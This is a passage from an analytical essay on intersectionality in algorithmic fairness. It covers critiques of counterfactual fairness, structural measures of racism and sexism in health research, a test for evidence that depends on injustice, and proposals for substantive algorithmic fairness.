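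The review is good evidence that many technical papers use a narrow idea of intersectionality, but its percentages are rough. With 30 papers, each one changes a percentage by more than three points. Searching for "intersectionality" also favours papers that use the word, as 26 of the 30 do, and the sample omits the influential paper by Kearns and colleagues, which never uses it. The sample does include several critical essays, among them Kong's, and these presumably raised the scores for power and context. The review dates from 2023, so it does not cover later research.

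The coding also has limits. Three people coded 11 of the papers and agreed on average about 83% of the time, but the other 19 had as few as one coder each. The bar for each tenet was low. One of the questions about complexity was whether a paper considers "cross-sectional social categories", which nearly any paper about subgroups does, so the 97% is not surprising. A paper could also meet the standard for power by mentioning the word once. Ovalle and colleagues point out that *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* refers to systems of power in its abstract and then hardly mentions them again. The share of papers with a real interest in power may therefore be lower than 53%.

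These also may not be the right standards. A paper that solves an estimation problem for small groups may be good without discussing its authors' social position, and 43% of the sample, including Kong's essay, did not discuss it. Ovalle and colleagues say that their questions are not a checklist for "true" intersectionality. Like Kong, they "do not reject subgroup fairness outright" and want researchers to combine it with an account of how the groups became unequal.

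### Counterfactual fairness

The critics discussed so far accept that race and sex can be columns in a dataset, but object to what the columns omit. Some critics go further and question whether race can be a variable of the kind causal models require. Their main target is counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus and colleagues proposed in 2017. It requires that a decision be the same as it would have been had the person belonged to a different group.

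Let A be the person's group, X the other recorded features, and U the background factors that group membership does not affect. Write Ŷ(A←b) for the prediction that the model would have made if the person's group had been b and U had stayed the same. Counterfactual fairness requires, for every possible prediction y and every other group b,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←b) = y | X = x, A = a)

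The left side describes the person as they are, and the right side the same person in the other group. The definition therefore compares people with alternative versions of themselves, whereas demographic parity compares group averages.

Suppose a college admits everyone with a test score of at least 75. In the researchers' causal model, Black applicants go to worse-funded schools, which lowers their scores by 8 points:

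score = u − 8 for a Black applicant, and score = u for a white applicant

Here u stands for everything besides race that affects an applicant's score. For a Black applicant who scores 70, the researchers infer from the score that u = 78. They then change the applicant's race in the model and recalculate the score, which becomes 78. The college rejects this applicant but would have admitted them if their race were different, so its rule is not counterfactually fair. A rule that used u instead of the score would be, but the college would need to know applicants' race to calculate u.

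Other causal measures capture only the direct effect of race. They change the applicant's race and hold the school, the neighbourhood and the test score fixed. The college passes on this measure because it considers only the score. Researchers who use causal models therefore have to decide for themselves which effects of race are unfair.

### Whether race can be a separate variable

In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to modularity, an assumption of the causal models behind both kinds of measure. Modularity means that a researcher can change one part of a model without changing how the other parts work. In the college example, race is one part and the effect of schools is another. The model assumes that a person has a race independently of schooling, and that race then causes worse schooling.

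Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects of race or sex are part of what race or sex is. For comparison, being a landlord does not cause someone to own a rented flat, because owning it is what makes the person a landlord. It would make no sense to ask what a landlord's income would be if the landlord owned no property but everything else stayed the same. In the same way, to be Black in the United States is partly to have a certain position in a history of segregated housing and schools. If a model removes all of that and keeps something called "race", it is unclear what is left beyond skin colour and ancestry.

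They add that the social facts explain why discrimination is wrong in a distinctive way. An employer who refused to hire people with attached earlobes would be irrational and unkind. Sex discrimination is a different kind of wrong because people have built a system of work, law and family life around sex, which they have not done around earlobes.

In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Alex Hanna, Emily Denton and colleagues argue that fairness researchers treat race as a fixed attribute of individuals, although governments and other institutions have drawn racial categories differently at different times. Race also has several dimensions, including how people identify themselves, how others see them, and their skin colour and ancestry. A woman might call herself Latina on a census form while a police officer records her as white. A dataset with one column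 for race will contain only one of these classifications. Hanna and colleagues think that treating race as an attribute makes the structural causes of unfairness seem less important.

In the college example, the researchers want to know what the Black applicant would have scored if white. If they imagine a white applicant from the same street and school, the score might rise by only 2 points, to 72, and the college would still reject the applicant. If they imagine someone from an average white family in the same state, it might rise by the full 8 points, and the college would admit the applicant. Both fit the description "the same person, but white", yet they lead to opposite verdicts on the same rule, which is why the objection matters in practice. Data could help to estimate either increase but could not show which imagined applicant is the right comparison.

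### What causal modellers reply

Several causal modellers have tried to narrow the question. James Greiner and Donald Rubin (2011) proposed studying the effect of perceived race instead of race itself. A decision-maker perceives an applicant's race at a particular moment, and an experimenter can change that perception, for example by putting a different name on a résumé. An, Huang and colleagues did this by randomly assigning identities to résumés that language models scored. They did not have to imagine how anyone's life would have gone with a different race. Because the assignment was random, the differences in average scores must be due to the identities.

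Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) suggest treating race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes skin colour, name, dialect and neighbourhood. Nobody can change the whole bundle, but researchers can often change one element or find a case where it changed by itself. This approach is consistent with much of what Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say about race, but it still allows causal research.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could respond that a name on a résumé affects employers only because of everything else employers associate with the group. It can also be hard to say which résumés are the same apart from race. If one applicant was president of the Black students' association and another was president of the sailing club, an experimenter has to decide whether that is a difference in race or in experience. Randomisation does not settle this, because the decision depends on a view about what race is.

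The causal modellers seem to have the stronger argument about single decisions. An employer's reaction to a name may depend on a long history, but the experiment shows that the name changed the result, which is what a rejected applicant would want to prove. Something that consists of social facts can also have further effects. Poverty, for example, consists partly of having a low income, and it can still make people ill later.

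Their reply works less well for counterfactual fairness, which depends on how a person's whole record would have differed. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues have suggested reducing the difficulty by looking for predictions that are approximately fair under several rival causal models at once. The college could check its rule against both the 2-point and the 8-point estimate. But someone still has to choose the models, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say they all make the same mistake.

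Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose replacing causal diagrams with diagrams of what makes up a social category, which would help people ask how changing some of the category's parts would change its meaning. Asking this might be a good way to decide whether a practice is discriminatory. It would not give a college a number to calculate, and they do not present it as a finished method.

### Categories as evidence of discrimination

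People need categories to prove discrimination, whatever race turns out to be. The women who sued General Motors lost partly because the court would not recognise "Black women" as a group that could bring a claim. Lawford-Smith and Phelan argue that the law should keep the single categories and add combined ones. A law that protected only people classed as oppressed in two or more ways would leave out a middle-class white woman whose employer discriminated against her for being a woman.

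Structural critics often rely on categories too. In *Mapping the Margins*, Crenshaw reports that the median income of Black women was $7,875, compared with $9,812 for white women and $12,609 for Black men. She also cites research from the Washington area finding that 64% of Black people who tried to rent in white neighbourhoods faced discrimination. She suggests that the rate might have been higher if the researchers had accounted for gender and family status, which is a request for more subgroup data.

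Madaio, Blodgett and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond “Fairness”*, point out that researchers who want to know whether a lender is racially biased often have to collect data on its customers' race. This means fitting people into a few fixed labels and storing sensitive information about groups that institutions have often used data to monitor. Madaio and colleagues also describe racism and sexism as interlocking systems that ordinary routines reproduce, and they think that equal performance across groups is not enough to make educational software just. Their warning about data is a reason to collect it carefully rather than not at all, because a lender that recorded no one's race would protect its customers' privacy but make its own discrimination very hard to prove.

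Hanna and colleagues' criticism is most useful here as advice about what to record. If loan officers discriminate when they meet applicants, an auditor needs to know how the officers saw them, which may differ from how the applicants describe themselves. If a face analysis program fails on darker skin, skin type is more informative than race, which is why *Gender Shades* used it. If the harm comes from badly funded schools, the most useful data may describe the school rather than the pupil.

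## Attempts to measure social structure

The information that subgroup audits leave out, such as how well a pupil's school is funded, often describes places and institutions rather than people. An auditor could add it to a dataset, but a column for neighbourhood poverty might just be a proxy for who lives there. Tang, London and colleagues (2026) try to define the right kind of variable in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*. They argue that fairness research has concentrated on discrimination by protected attribute and should also measure structural injustice through social determinants. A social determinant is a measurable condition of a place or institution that shapes the outcomes of the people in it.

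### School funding and ZIP codes

Under their definition, a social determinant has to meet three conditions:

- It belongs to a context, such as a neighbourhood, a school or a jurisdiction, and everyone in that context has the same value.
- It describes a condition that differs between contexts largely because of social forces, such as how governments spend money.
- If analysts calculate it by counting or averaging people, they use boundaries that someone drew without regard to the characteristics of those people.

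| Variable | Belongs to a context | Socially shaped condition | Independent boundaries | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's race | No | – | – | Protected attribute |
| ZIP code | Yes | No | Yes | Not a social determinant |
| School funding per pupil in a ZIP code area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Social determinant |
| Racial composition of a ZIP code area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Social determinant |
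| Racial composition of a redlined district | Yes | Yes | No | Proxy for a protected attribute |

Everyone in an area shares its ZIP code. The code only labels a set of postal routes, but it can stand in for local conditions such as air quality or the intensity of policing. Tang and colleagues point out that nobody can improve a ZIP code, but a state can improve the school funding within it.

The last row refers to maps that the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, drew in the 1930s. The mapmakers used residents' race to set district boundaries, so the share of Black residents in a district partly reflects the mapmakers' choices. The postal service drew ZIP code boundaries for other reasons, so the share of Black residents in a ZIP code area counts as a social determinant.

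That classification is a little uncomfortable, because a lender that set interest rates by the racial composition of ZIP code areas would be doing much the same thing as the old maps. Tang and colleagues anticipate this problem and call it "proxy laundering". They recommend checking how closely each social determinant tracks protected attributes and recalculating it with different boundaries. They would also normally limit its use to audits rather than decisions about individuals. So a variable can meet all three conditions and still be a bad input to a lending model.

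The definition is most useful for describing differences within a group. Two Black women of the same age might live in the same state, one near a good hospital and the other an hour's drive from any doctor. A subgroup audit puts the two women in the same group, but puts the second in a different group from a white neighbour with the same long drive. Adding disability or first language would not help, because the two women could share those as well. Many fairness researchers could not study the drive with the data they usually use. Adult, a census dataset they often use to test new methods, contains no addresses, and its more recent replacement leaves them out of nearly all its prediction tasks.

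### A quota in two regions

Tang and colleagues use a mathematical model of college admissions to argue that a remedy based only on race can harm people in poor places. Applicants live in a rich region or a poor one. Applicants from an under-represented racial minority are fewer overall and more likely than others to live in the poor region. Within each region, academic scores have the same distribution for every race, but the share of applicants above any given score is at least as large in the rich region as in the poor one. The college has fewer places than applicants and reserves some for the minority.

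The assumption about scores reflects the premise that race has no inherent effect on learning. It also leaves out discrimination inside schools, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge is important.

Say there are 1,000 applicants for 120 places.

| | Poor region | Rich region | Total | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants | 300 | 100 | 400 | 60 |
| Other applicants | 300 | 300 | 600 | 60 |

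In proportion to their numbers, minority applicants would get 48 places. With 60, the college admits 15% of them and 10% of the others. According to the theorem, other applicants from the poor region will need a higher score than minority applicants from the rich region unless, at some score,

share of rich region above it / share of poor region above it ≥ minority admission rate / other admission rate

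The right side here is 15/10, or 1.5. Suppose 10% of the poor region's applicants score at least 80, so that 80 is the cut-off for its non-minority applicants. If 12% of the rich region's applicants reach 80, the college has to set the cut-off below 80 to admit 15% of the minority applicants there. Some of them then get in with scores too low for a non-minority applicant from the poor region. But if 20% of the rich region's applicants reach 80, the cut-off for its minority applicants is above 80, and the reversal disappears.

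The quota is less likely to burden poor white applicants when the regions are very unequal and more likely to do so as conditions improve, which Tang and colleagues call a paradox. A larger quota also makes the burden more likely because it raises the right side of the formula.

However, the proof also needs an unlisted assumption that the college admits the same share of each racial group from both regions. An ordinary quota would have one cut-off for minority applicants and another for everyone else. Since minority applicants come more often from the poor region, a smaller share of them reaches any given score, and the college can only admit a larger share of them by lowering their cut-off. Other applicants from the poor region would then always need a higher score than minority applicants from the rich one, however unequal the regions were. The warning about poor white applicants therefore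 holds up well, but the paradox depends on how the college sets its cut-offs.

The Supreme Court ruled out strict racial quotas in 1978, so the model's practical value is in comparing policies. Tang and colleagues also examine plans like the one in Texas, which guarantees university places to the top tenth of each high school class. In the example, such a plan would admit the top 12% of each region, or 72 applicants from the poor one and 48 from the rich one. It would move places to the poor region regardless of applicants' race, but would admit only 48 minority applicants, 12 fewer than the quota. Knowing how the regions differ does not settle which result is fairer.

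### Incomes in California and breast cancer screening

Tang and colleagues then looked for the same kind of difference in real data. They took 2023 census records for California, which divide the state into areas of at least 100,000 people, and linked them to the Area Deprivation Index, a ranking of places by socioeconomic disadvantage. The median annual income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived.

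The comparison shows how much variation a single figure for Black women can hide. It is weaker evidence that places cause the difference, because low income is part of what makes an area count as disadvantaged, and people who earn more can afford to move to a less disadvantaged area.

A further test used the census data to train models that predict income. Without correction, one model's rates of favourable predictions differed between racial groups by up to 13.0 percentage points. Enforcing demographic parity reduced the overall gap to 1.2 points. But in the most deprived areas, the corrected model still made favourable predictions for 56.6% of white residents and 45.5% of Asian residents, a gap of 11 points.

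The health study used records of about 54,000 screening mammograms for 45,000 patients between 2012 and 2022 from OSF HealthCare, a hospital system that serves both cities and rural areas. White women in the most deprived areas had their first recorded screening more than three years later on average than white women in the least deprived areas, and the medians differed by nearly five years. The hospital system had one screening guideline for everyone, so differences in its medical advice are unlikely to explain the gap. Transport and access to clinics may explain some of the delay. Part of it could also come from an older population in the poorer areas or from screenings before 2012 that the records do not include.

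Tang and colleagues estimated what earlier screening might achieve by simulating 100,000 people in each kind of area, with cancers starting at the ages that national statistics would predict. They gave 10,000 people in the poor area a first screening. When the screening ages followed the poor area's own pattern, about 1,367 of these people were first screened by the time their cancer began. With the rich area's pattern, 1,461 were, about 7% more. The simulation assumes that people are screened regularly afterwards. It also assumes that the poor area has already acquired the rich area's pattern, so it cannot show whether buses, new clinics or something else would bring this about. Tang and colleagues state that they are not making causal claims about the barriers.

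### Whether deprivation is one more attribute

Tang and colleagues want to know what makes places different to begin with, whereas existing fairness methods try to keep disparities between groups of people small when a model moves from one place to another. This is their answer to the possible objection that no new theory is needed, because an auditor could treat neighbourhood deprivation as one more protected attribute and use those methods to equalise a model's results across its values.

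Their own proposals give the sceptic some support. One, Social Determinant Parity, compares outcomes across levels of deprivation much as demographic parity compares them across races. The mathematics is the same, and a college could satisfy the measure by adjusting its admissions while the schools stayed as badly funded as before. But deprivation, unlike race, can be changed, so a government that finds a gap between well-funded and badly funded schools can also change the funding.

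The other objection they consider is that causal models of race already include these conditions. In such a model, an arrow from race to education might summarise the effect of segregated schools. But a researcher who changes an applicant's race in the model does not directly learn what better school funding would do for that applicant, or for a white pupil in the same school. Asking about funding also avoids the objection that race is not a separate variable researchers can change, because the researcher changes the funding instead.

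However, adding places to a causal model is harder than adding a column to a dataset. Most causal methods assume that changing one person's circumstances leaves everyone else unaffected, and this can be false in a neighbourhood. If a programme raised the incomes of half the families there, shops might open and the other half might find work in them. Tang and colleagues call for models with separate layers for people and places, but do not build one.

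### Racism and sexism as properties of states

Public health researchers have had a similar problem with intersectionality. According to *Future Directions for Incorporating Intersectionality Into Quantitative Population Health Research* (Agénor, 2020), most quantitative studies had examined people's multiple identities rather than the inequalities that affect them. Some researchers now measure racism and sexism as properties of US states, which make many of the laws on schools, voting and prisons. They then compare the health of residents across states.

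Homan developed a measure of structural sexism that covers inequality between men and women in a state, inequality between spouses, and individuals' views of women's roles. Women exposed to more sexism in their state or their marriage had more chronic conditions. Homan, Brown and King (2021), in *Structural Intersectionality as a New Direction for Health Disparities Research*, extended the approach to several systems at once. They used administrative data to measure structural racism, structural sexism and income inequality in each state, and linked these measures to a national survey of individuals' health.

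They analysed the data with multilevel models, which estimate the effects of personal and state characteristics together. In outline,

a person's health = personal characteristics + state's racism + state's sexism + state's income inequality + combinations of these + everything else

The three kinds of inequality were not strongly correlated across states, so a state could score high on one and low on another. They were most consistently associated with poor health among Black women.

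*Improving The Measurement Of Structural Racism To Achieve Antiracist Health Policy* contrasts a structural intersectionality approach with simpler designs. A researcher could measure racism in each state and check whether it affects Black women more than Black men. That design measures racism structurally but treats gender as a personal trait. A structural intersectionality approach also measures sexism in each state and examines how the two systems jointly affect a particular group.

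In her doctoral dissertation, *Reproductive health impacts of structural gendered racism*, Riley (2024) objects to scoring racism and sexism separately, because intersectionality holds that they cannot be separated. She instead compares white men with Black women on nine indicators: college education, service work, poverty, home ownership, health insurance, residential segregation, voting, political representation and incarceration. She expresses each comparison as a ratio, which is 2 if, for example, 40% of a state's white men and 20% of its Black women have degrees. She inverts the ratio for disadvantages such as poverty, so a figure above 1 always means white men are better off.

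Riley then used a statistical method that sorts states into classes with similar patterns of ratios, treating the ratios as signs of something that nobody can observe directly. She compared the risk of preterm birth (before 37 weeks) across the classes, using about 3.6 million births from 2019. She adjusted for the mother's age, any earlier births, the baby's sex and whether the state once had slavery or Jim Crow segregation laws.

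| Class | States | Where gaps were widest | Black–white gap in preterm birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, in the Southeast | Political representation, segregation | Second largest |
| 2 | 16, widely spread | Voting, political representation | Third largest |
| 3 | 11, mostly Midwest and mid-Atlantic | Education, jobs, poverty, home ownership, segregation | Largest |
| 4 | 15, mostly North and West | Jobs, poverty, home ownership, insurance, voting, prison, political representation | Smallest |

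Black mothers had a higher risk in Class 3 than in Class 2, which fits the idea that linked gaps in schooling, work and housing are harmful. Class 4 fits less well, because it had wide gaps on more indicators than any other class but the smallest racial gap in preterm births. Riley infers that her measure is missing something and suggests it may be abortion restrictions, which are more common in Class 1 than in Class 4.

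The use of ratios may be another reason. If a state's white men and Black women are both poor, the ratio for poverty is close to 1, although poverty could still be damaging everyone's health. Class 1 had relatively narrow gaps on the social and economic indicators, but also the lowest median incomes and the highest overall rate of preterm births.

Comparing only white men with Black women also makes it impossible to tell whether a ratio reflects inequality by race or by sex. For example, 40% of white men and 20% of Black women might have degrees in each of two states. If 40% of white women and 20% of Black men have degrees in the first state, the gap there is entirely by race. If 20% of white women and 40% of Black men have them in the second, the gap there is entirely by sex. The ratio is 2 in both states, though they probably need different policies.

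Riley could answer that real states are never so tidy, but two systems can be distinguishable even if they are inseparable. Dembroff's *Intersection Is Not Identity, or How to Distinguish Overlapping Systems of Injustice* compares them to a statue and its clay, which are always in the same place but explain different things. On this view, separate scores for racism and sexism are compatible with intersectionality if researchers also study how the two combine.

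### What a comparison of states can establish

Fifty states are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides racism and sexism. Riley notes that some mothers had probably moved between states, and that statewide figures hide differences between cities and counties. Her adjustment for history is also limited because all eight Class 1 states had both slavery and Jim Crow laws, which leaves no Class 1 state without that history for comparison.

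Looking at a group that should not suffer the same harm can narrow down the explanations. Brown and Homan (2024), in *Structural Racism and Health Stratification*, combined several indicators into a single scale of structural racism for each state. Higher scores went with worse health for Black residents but not for white residents. If bad hospitals or general poverty were the whole explanation, white residents in high-scoring states would probably be less healthy too. *A State-Level Examination into Structural Racism and Racialized Disparities* similarly found that states with more structural racism had a higher ratio of Black to white rates of sexually transmitted infections. Neither result rules out another cause that mainly affects Black residents, such as the kinds of jobs available to them.

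Change over time is usually better evidence. Two kinds of observation support the conclusion that social conditions affect outcomes, according to Amemiya and colleagues. A disadvantaged group's outcomes might improve when its conditions do, or a more advantaged group that started with similar traits might do better under better conditions. As an example of the first kind, Das, Casey and Gemmill (2024) followed US counties and found that shifts away from concentrated Black poverty came before reductions in the risk of preterm birth, especially among Black populations. A county's permanent features are less likely to explain such a change, although other things may have changed in the same years. The improvements did not appear large enough to close the racial gap.

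Most of this research estimates how much harm social conditions do. An institution that has to act on today's data needs a way to judge whether a particular piece of evidence depends on those conditions.

### Predictive policing and evenly placed cameras

*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two systems for sending out police patrols. One predicts where crime will happen from records of past crime. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches footage from nearby cameras for suspects and directs officers to the area. Both systems would send more patrols to minority neighbourhoods, because structural injustice has concentrated violent crime there. Innocent residents of those neighbourhoods would therefore face more mistaken stops and more police violence.

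Loi and colleagues think the predictive system is nevertheless less fair, and that existing theories cannot explain why. Even if a department demanded stronger evidence from the predictive system until the two systems had equal false positive rates, the predictive system would still seem less fair. The idea of compounding injustice does not explain the difference either, since both systems add to the burdens of already disadvantaged people.

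Their explanation is that past crime records are informative only because of the injustice, whereas footage would be informative without it. The test they propose has four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence informative about the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of structural injustice.
3. If it is, consider a nearby possible world without the unjust mechanism.
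4. Check whether the evidence would still be informative there.

For past crime records, they describe a mechanism in which redlining and segregation lead to underfunded schools and scarce jobs, which lead to concentrated poverty and crime. They argue that the records fail the test because, without segregation, the location of past crimes would probably be a poor predictor of future ones. Camera footage passes because cameras would work the same way in a just city.

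Some past records pass too. A busy railway station attracts pickpockets because it is crowded, and a series of burglaries on one street may mean that the burglar will return. Predictive policing based on such patterns would be no more objectionable than the cameras.

The test result alone does not determine whether anyone may use the evidence. Loi and colleagues say that failing the test is a reason for caution when the use is punitive, but may be a reason to use the evidence when the use is supportive. In one of their examples, a hospital has a scarce drug that works less well in patients with diabetes. Injustice may have made diabetes more common in some communities, but the drug would still work less well for diabetic patients in a just world, so a diagnosis of diabetes passes the test. Unstable housing might also predict poor results, because patients without a settled home find it harder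 to store medicine and attend appointments. This evidence fails the test, since better support would remove the connection. The hospital therefore has a reason not to refuse these patients the drug, and a reason to offer them transport or help with housing.

### How to specify a world without the injustice

The test requires a judgement about a world that nobody can observe. Critics could object that redlining and segregation have affected American cities so deeply that nobody can imagine those cities without them and keep everything else the same. Loi and colleagues answer that many mechanisms, such as the optics of a camera or the chemistry of a drug, do not depend on social justice. They also think the judgement requires only reasonable confidence. In a just city, for example, eyewitnesses would almost certainly still report crimes, while ZIP codes would probably stop predicting who repays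 a loan.

This answers the objection for the clearest cases, but past crime records are harder. Someone applying the test could imagine a city where race has never affected where people live, but rents still separate rich from poor. Crime might well cluster in the poorer districts, and then past records would pass the test. For them to fail, one may have to imagine the city without concentrated poverty as well. People who disagree about whether economic segregation is unjust will therefore disagree about whether the records pass, even if they agree on all the facts about crime.

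Evidence can also lose only part of its value. Loi and colleagues cite an estimate that violent crime is on average five times as common in Black neighbourhoods as in white ones. If the ratio in a fairer world were 1.5, past records would be less informative but not useless. The test as stated gives a pass or a fail, but it should probably report how much of the connection would remain.

The share of the cameras' alerts that are correct depends on how common assaults are. Suppose the cameras detect 90% of assaults and raise a false alarm in 1% of the hours without one. If there is an assault in one of every 100 hours, 10,000 hours would produce 90 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so 48% of alerts would be correct. If assaults fell to one in every 500 hours, there would be 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only 15% would be correct. In both cases, an alert multiplies the odds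 of an assault by 90. "Informative" in the test has to refer to this multiplier, because injustice affects the amount of crime and therefore the share of alerts that are correct.

A researcher could look for cities with little racial or economic segregation and measure how well past crime predicts future crime there. Such cities would differ in other ways too, but data from them would at least replace some of the guesswork about an imagined world.

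The test has a different limit in the case of the US health algorithm that used past spending as a sign of need. If hospitals spent equally on equally ill patients, spending would be a better sign of need than it is now, so the evidence passes the test even though relying on it denied care to Black patients. The test identifies evidence that is informative because of injustice, so it can miss evidence that injustice has made misleading. Loi and colleagues allow for this by treating the test as one filter among other moral considerations, and an auditor would still need to check the records for measurement error.

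### Power, categories and testimony

Most of the indicators in these studies measure results, such as who owns a home or has a degree. Riley acknowledges that these results come from policies and institutional practices. A home ownership ratio does not show who wrote the lending rules or who profited from them, and Riley calls for research on who benefits from keeping such arrangements in place.

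Researchers may also leave power out of a measure for statistical reasons. *Developing an Intergenerational Model of Structural Racism Exposure among Women* linked the birth records of Black mothers and their daughters in South Carolina to 22 county indicators in five areas of life. The researchers excluded one area, political participation, because the statistical model did not fit it well, as it did the other four. That was a reasonable decision about measurement, but it left voting out of their account of structural racism.

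An alternative is to measure rules directly. *Felony disenfranchisement laws and racial inequities in women's self-rated health* measures how strictly each state bars people with felony convictions from voting, and relates this to the health of Black and white women. A law has a date and a record of who voted for it, and a legislature can repeal it. But one law is only a small part of a social structure, and much of what Young described in her story about housing is not written in any law.

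The measures also use most categories and boundaries as given. Tang and colleagues exclude the racial composition of redlined districts because the mapmakers used race to draw the lines. That makes sense for a variable meant to describe conditions independently of who lives there. But drawing those lines was one of the clearest acts of structural racism in American housing, and a dataset that makes the same exclusion will need another way to record it.

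Riley's measure has a related problem with racial categories, because its ratios compare only Black women and white men. She uses this comparison on the theory that anti-Black racism shaped the institutions that affect everyone else. The results for Indigenous, Asian, Latina and multiracial mothers were mixed. She suggests that other measures, such as immigration enforcement, may matter more for some of these groups, and that broad labels like "Asian" hide large differences within a group.

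Agénor and Riley both think that quantitative research needs to be combined with other kinds. Agénor calls for qualitative and historical work, and Riley recommends working with organisers and residents to find out how institutions operate in each state. Riley's dissertation includes a study of doulas in Seattle, who support pregnant women from backgrounds similar to their own. In Crenshaw's study, some of the immigrant wives could not use a telephone in private, which no state index would have revealed.

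## What the structural reading leaves unsettled

A county with good data on schools, housing and policing might learn exactly why its Black defendants have more new arrests than its white defendants. The developer of its risk score, the judge who reads the score and the agency that pays for it would still have to decide what to do. Critics say the structural reading gives them little help. They also question whether it leaves anyone accountable and whether it depends on political views that many people reject. They worry too that talk of structure can hide an ordinary act of discrimination or a badly built model.

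### Green's three steps

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, tries to turn a structural diagnosis into a procedure. He calls the usual approach "formal algorithmic fairness", because it looks at a single decision and asks whether the procedure treats like cases alike. His alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", aims to reduce social hierarchies, meaning lasting arrangements in which dominant groups treat others as inferior. It has three steps:

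1. Ask whether the disparity in the data reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If the answer to both questions is no, ordinary fairness measures are appropriate.
2. Otherwise, look for reforms on either side of the decision. Upstream reforms reduce the disparity that exists before anyone decides. Downstream reforms reduce what people lose when the decision goes against them.
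3. Ask whether an algorithm could help with any of these reforms, and whether it would have the intended effect in practice.

For pretrial detention, Green's upstream reforms include better access to education, welfare and affordable housing. He cites research linking all three to less crime. Downstream, a county could detain fewer people regardless of their risk, or offer high-risk defendants support instead of jail. Algorithms have a smaller part in this plan. Several US states, for example, use them to clear old criminal records faster.

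The title of Green's paper refers to the theorem that calibration and equal error rates conflict when base rates differ. Upstream reform could make the two compatible by equalising the base rates, but it would not guarantee both, as Hedden's coin example showed.

Downstream reform lowers the stakes of the conflict but does not resolve it. Suppose a county uses the score from the earlier example on the same two groups of 1,000 defendants. It used to detain everyone flagged, but now detains only those flagged defendants who face charges of serious violence, who make up one fifth of those flagged in every category.

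| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Detained before the reform, among people with no new arrest | 150 of 500 (30%) | 90 of 700 (12.9%) |
| Detained after the reform, among people with no new arrest | 30 of 500 (6%) | 18 of 700 (2.6%) |

The first group's rate is still more than twice the second's, but 192 fewer people are jailed on a mistaken prediction. The county also releases 448 people who will be arrested again. Green replies that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without seeing recidivism rise. He also cites a study that found detention prevents some crime in the short term but makes defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect.

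Green admits that his steps are not a precise roadmap, and thinks no plan for political reform could be one. To narrow the options, he borrows a method from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright: list the desirable reforms, keep those that would probably work, then choose among those that could win enough support. He expects people to disagree at the first step. Supporters of formal fairness tend to answer no to both of that step's questions, even about pretrial detention. Green wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant voice in the answer. This is reasonable, but it does not help when members of those communities disagree.

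The procedure is more useful to legislatures and agencies than to judges. A legislature can change which charges allow detention, and an agency can pay for support services. A judge can do neither and has to decide each case under existing law.

### Ten desiderata and a workshop

In *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025) extend Green's approach to intersectionality. They propose ten desiderata, or minimal requirements, for people who design, assess or use algorithms.

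| Area | Desiderata |
|---|---|
| Assumptions about knowledge | Question whether the decision process is neutral; state one's own social position; name oppression instead of speaking only of "bias" |
| Social categories | Question what the categories mean; avoid weighing or ranking forms of oppression |
| The system in its setting | Map who holds power; expect small changes to affect groups differently; match the system's purpose to its context and effects; consider privilege as well as disadvantage |
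| Possible benefits | Look for ways in which algorithms could serve intersectional aims |

Most of these are matters for a developer to think about. The clearest instruction is in the discussion of power, where Mirsch and colleagues give technical staff two duties. The first is to repair harms that the system directly causes. The second is to recognise the limits of what they can fix when a harm comes mainly from wider institutions, and to refuse or redirect the project. Under the first duty, the maker of the health algorithm would have had to change its outcome variable, since predicting cost directly caused Black patients to miss out on care.

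Refusing a project has consequences too, because someone will usually make the decisions the system would have made by other means. When Amsterdam gave up its welfare model, caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate. A developer would need to know how well caseworkers do this before concluding that refusal was less harmful.

The advice against ranking oppression is also hard to follow on a limited budget. Mirsch and colleagues recommend starting with the people whom existing data leaves out, and quote Crenshaw's view that meeting the needs of the most disadvantaged would help others. An auditor who can afford only two investigations would still have to put some groups first. Mirsch and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements are often complex and costly, and leave feasibility studies and practical cases to future work.

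Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, took their advice from existing research and then asked practitioners about it. They collected 268 papers that mentioned intersectionality from two conferences on AI and society. They kept the 63 that dealt with matters such as power or social context, and extracted 206 recommendations. They sorted these into five themes:

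- working with other disciplines
- reflecting on the team's own social position
- giving affected communities a share in running the project
- analysing power and social context
- questioning data and measures

Some of the recommendations are specific, such as asking at the start whether AI suits the problem at all, paying community members for their time, and setting up a safe way to complain. One of the papers described borrowers in India who could face shame or other harm if they complained individually, and proposed collective, anonymous complaints instead.

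Vethman and colleagues presented a draft of their recommendations to 27 people at a Dutch research institute, including data scientists, managers and a human rights lawyer. Some doubted they had the influence to follow the recommendations, because projects often begin with the available data, and funding sometimes makes an AI product a goal in itself. Others feared having blind spots and wanted a checklist. One asked, "There can be so many intersections. How do you check all of them?" But participants also thought the recommendations could help them persuade managers and funders.

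The workshop tested whether practitioners found the advice clear and usable. All the participants had chosen to attend, and Vethman and colleagues have not yet checked the recommendations with activists or people whom AI systems have harmed. None of these three papers tests whether projects that follow the advice treat people better. A public agency could test this by giving the recommendations to a random half of its project teams, then comparing what the two groups build and how many people successfully appeal against the results.

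### Who is answerable

In Young's housing story, Sandy loses her home although nobody breaks a rule. Each landlord, lender and planner could truthfully say that the shortage of housing was not their fault. If structural injustice always works like this, a company that uses a harmful algorithm could also truthfully say that the harm was not its fault.

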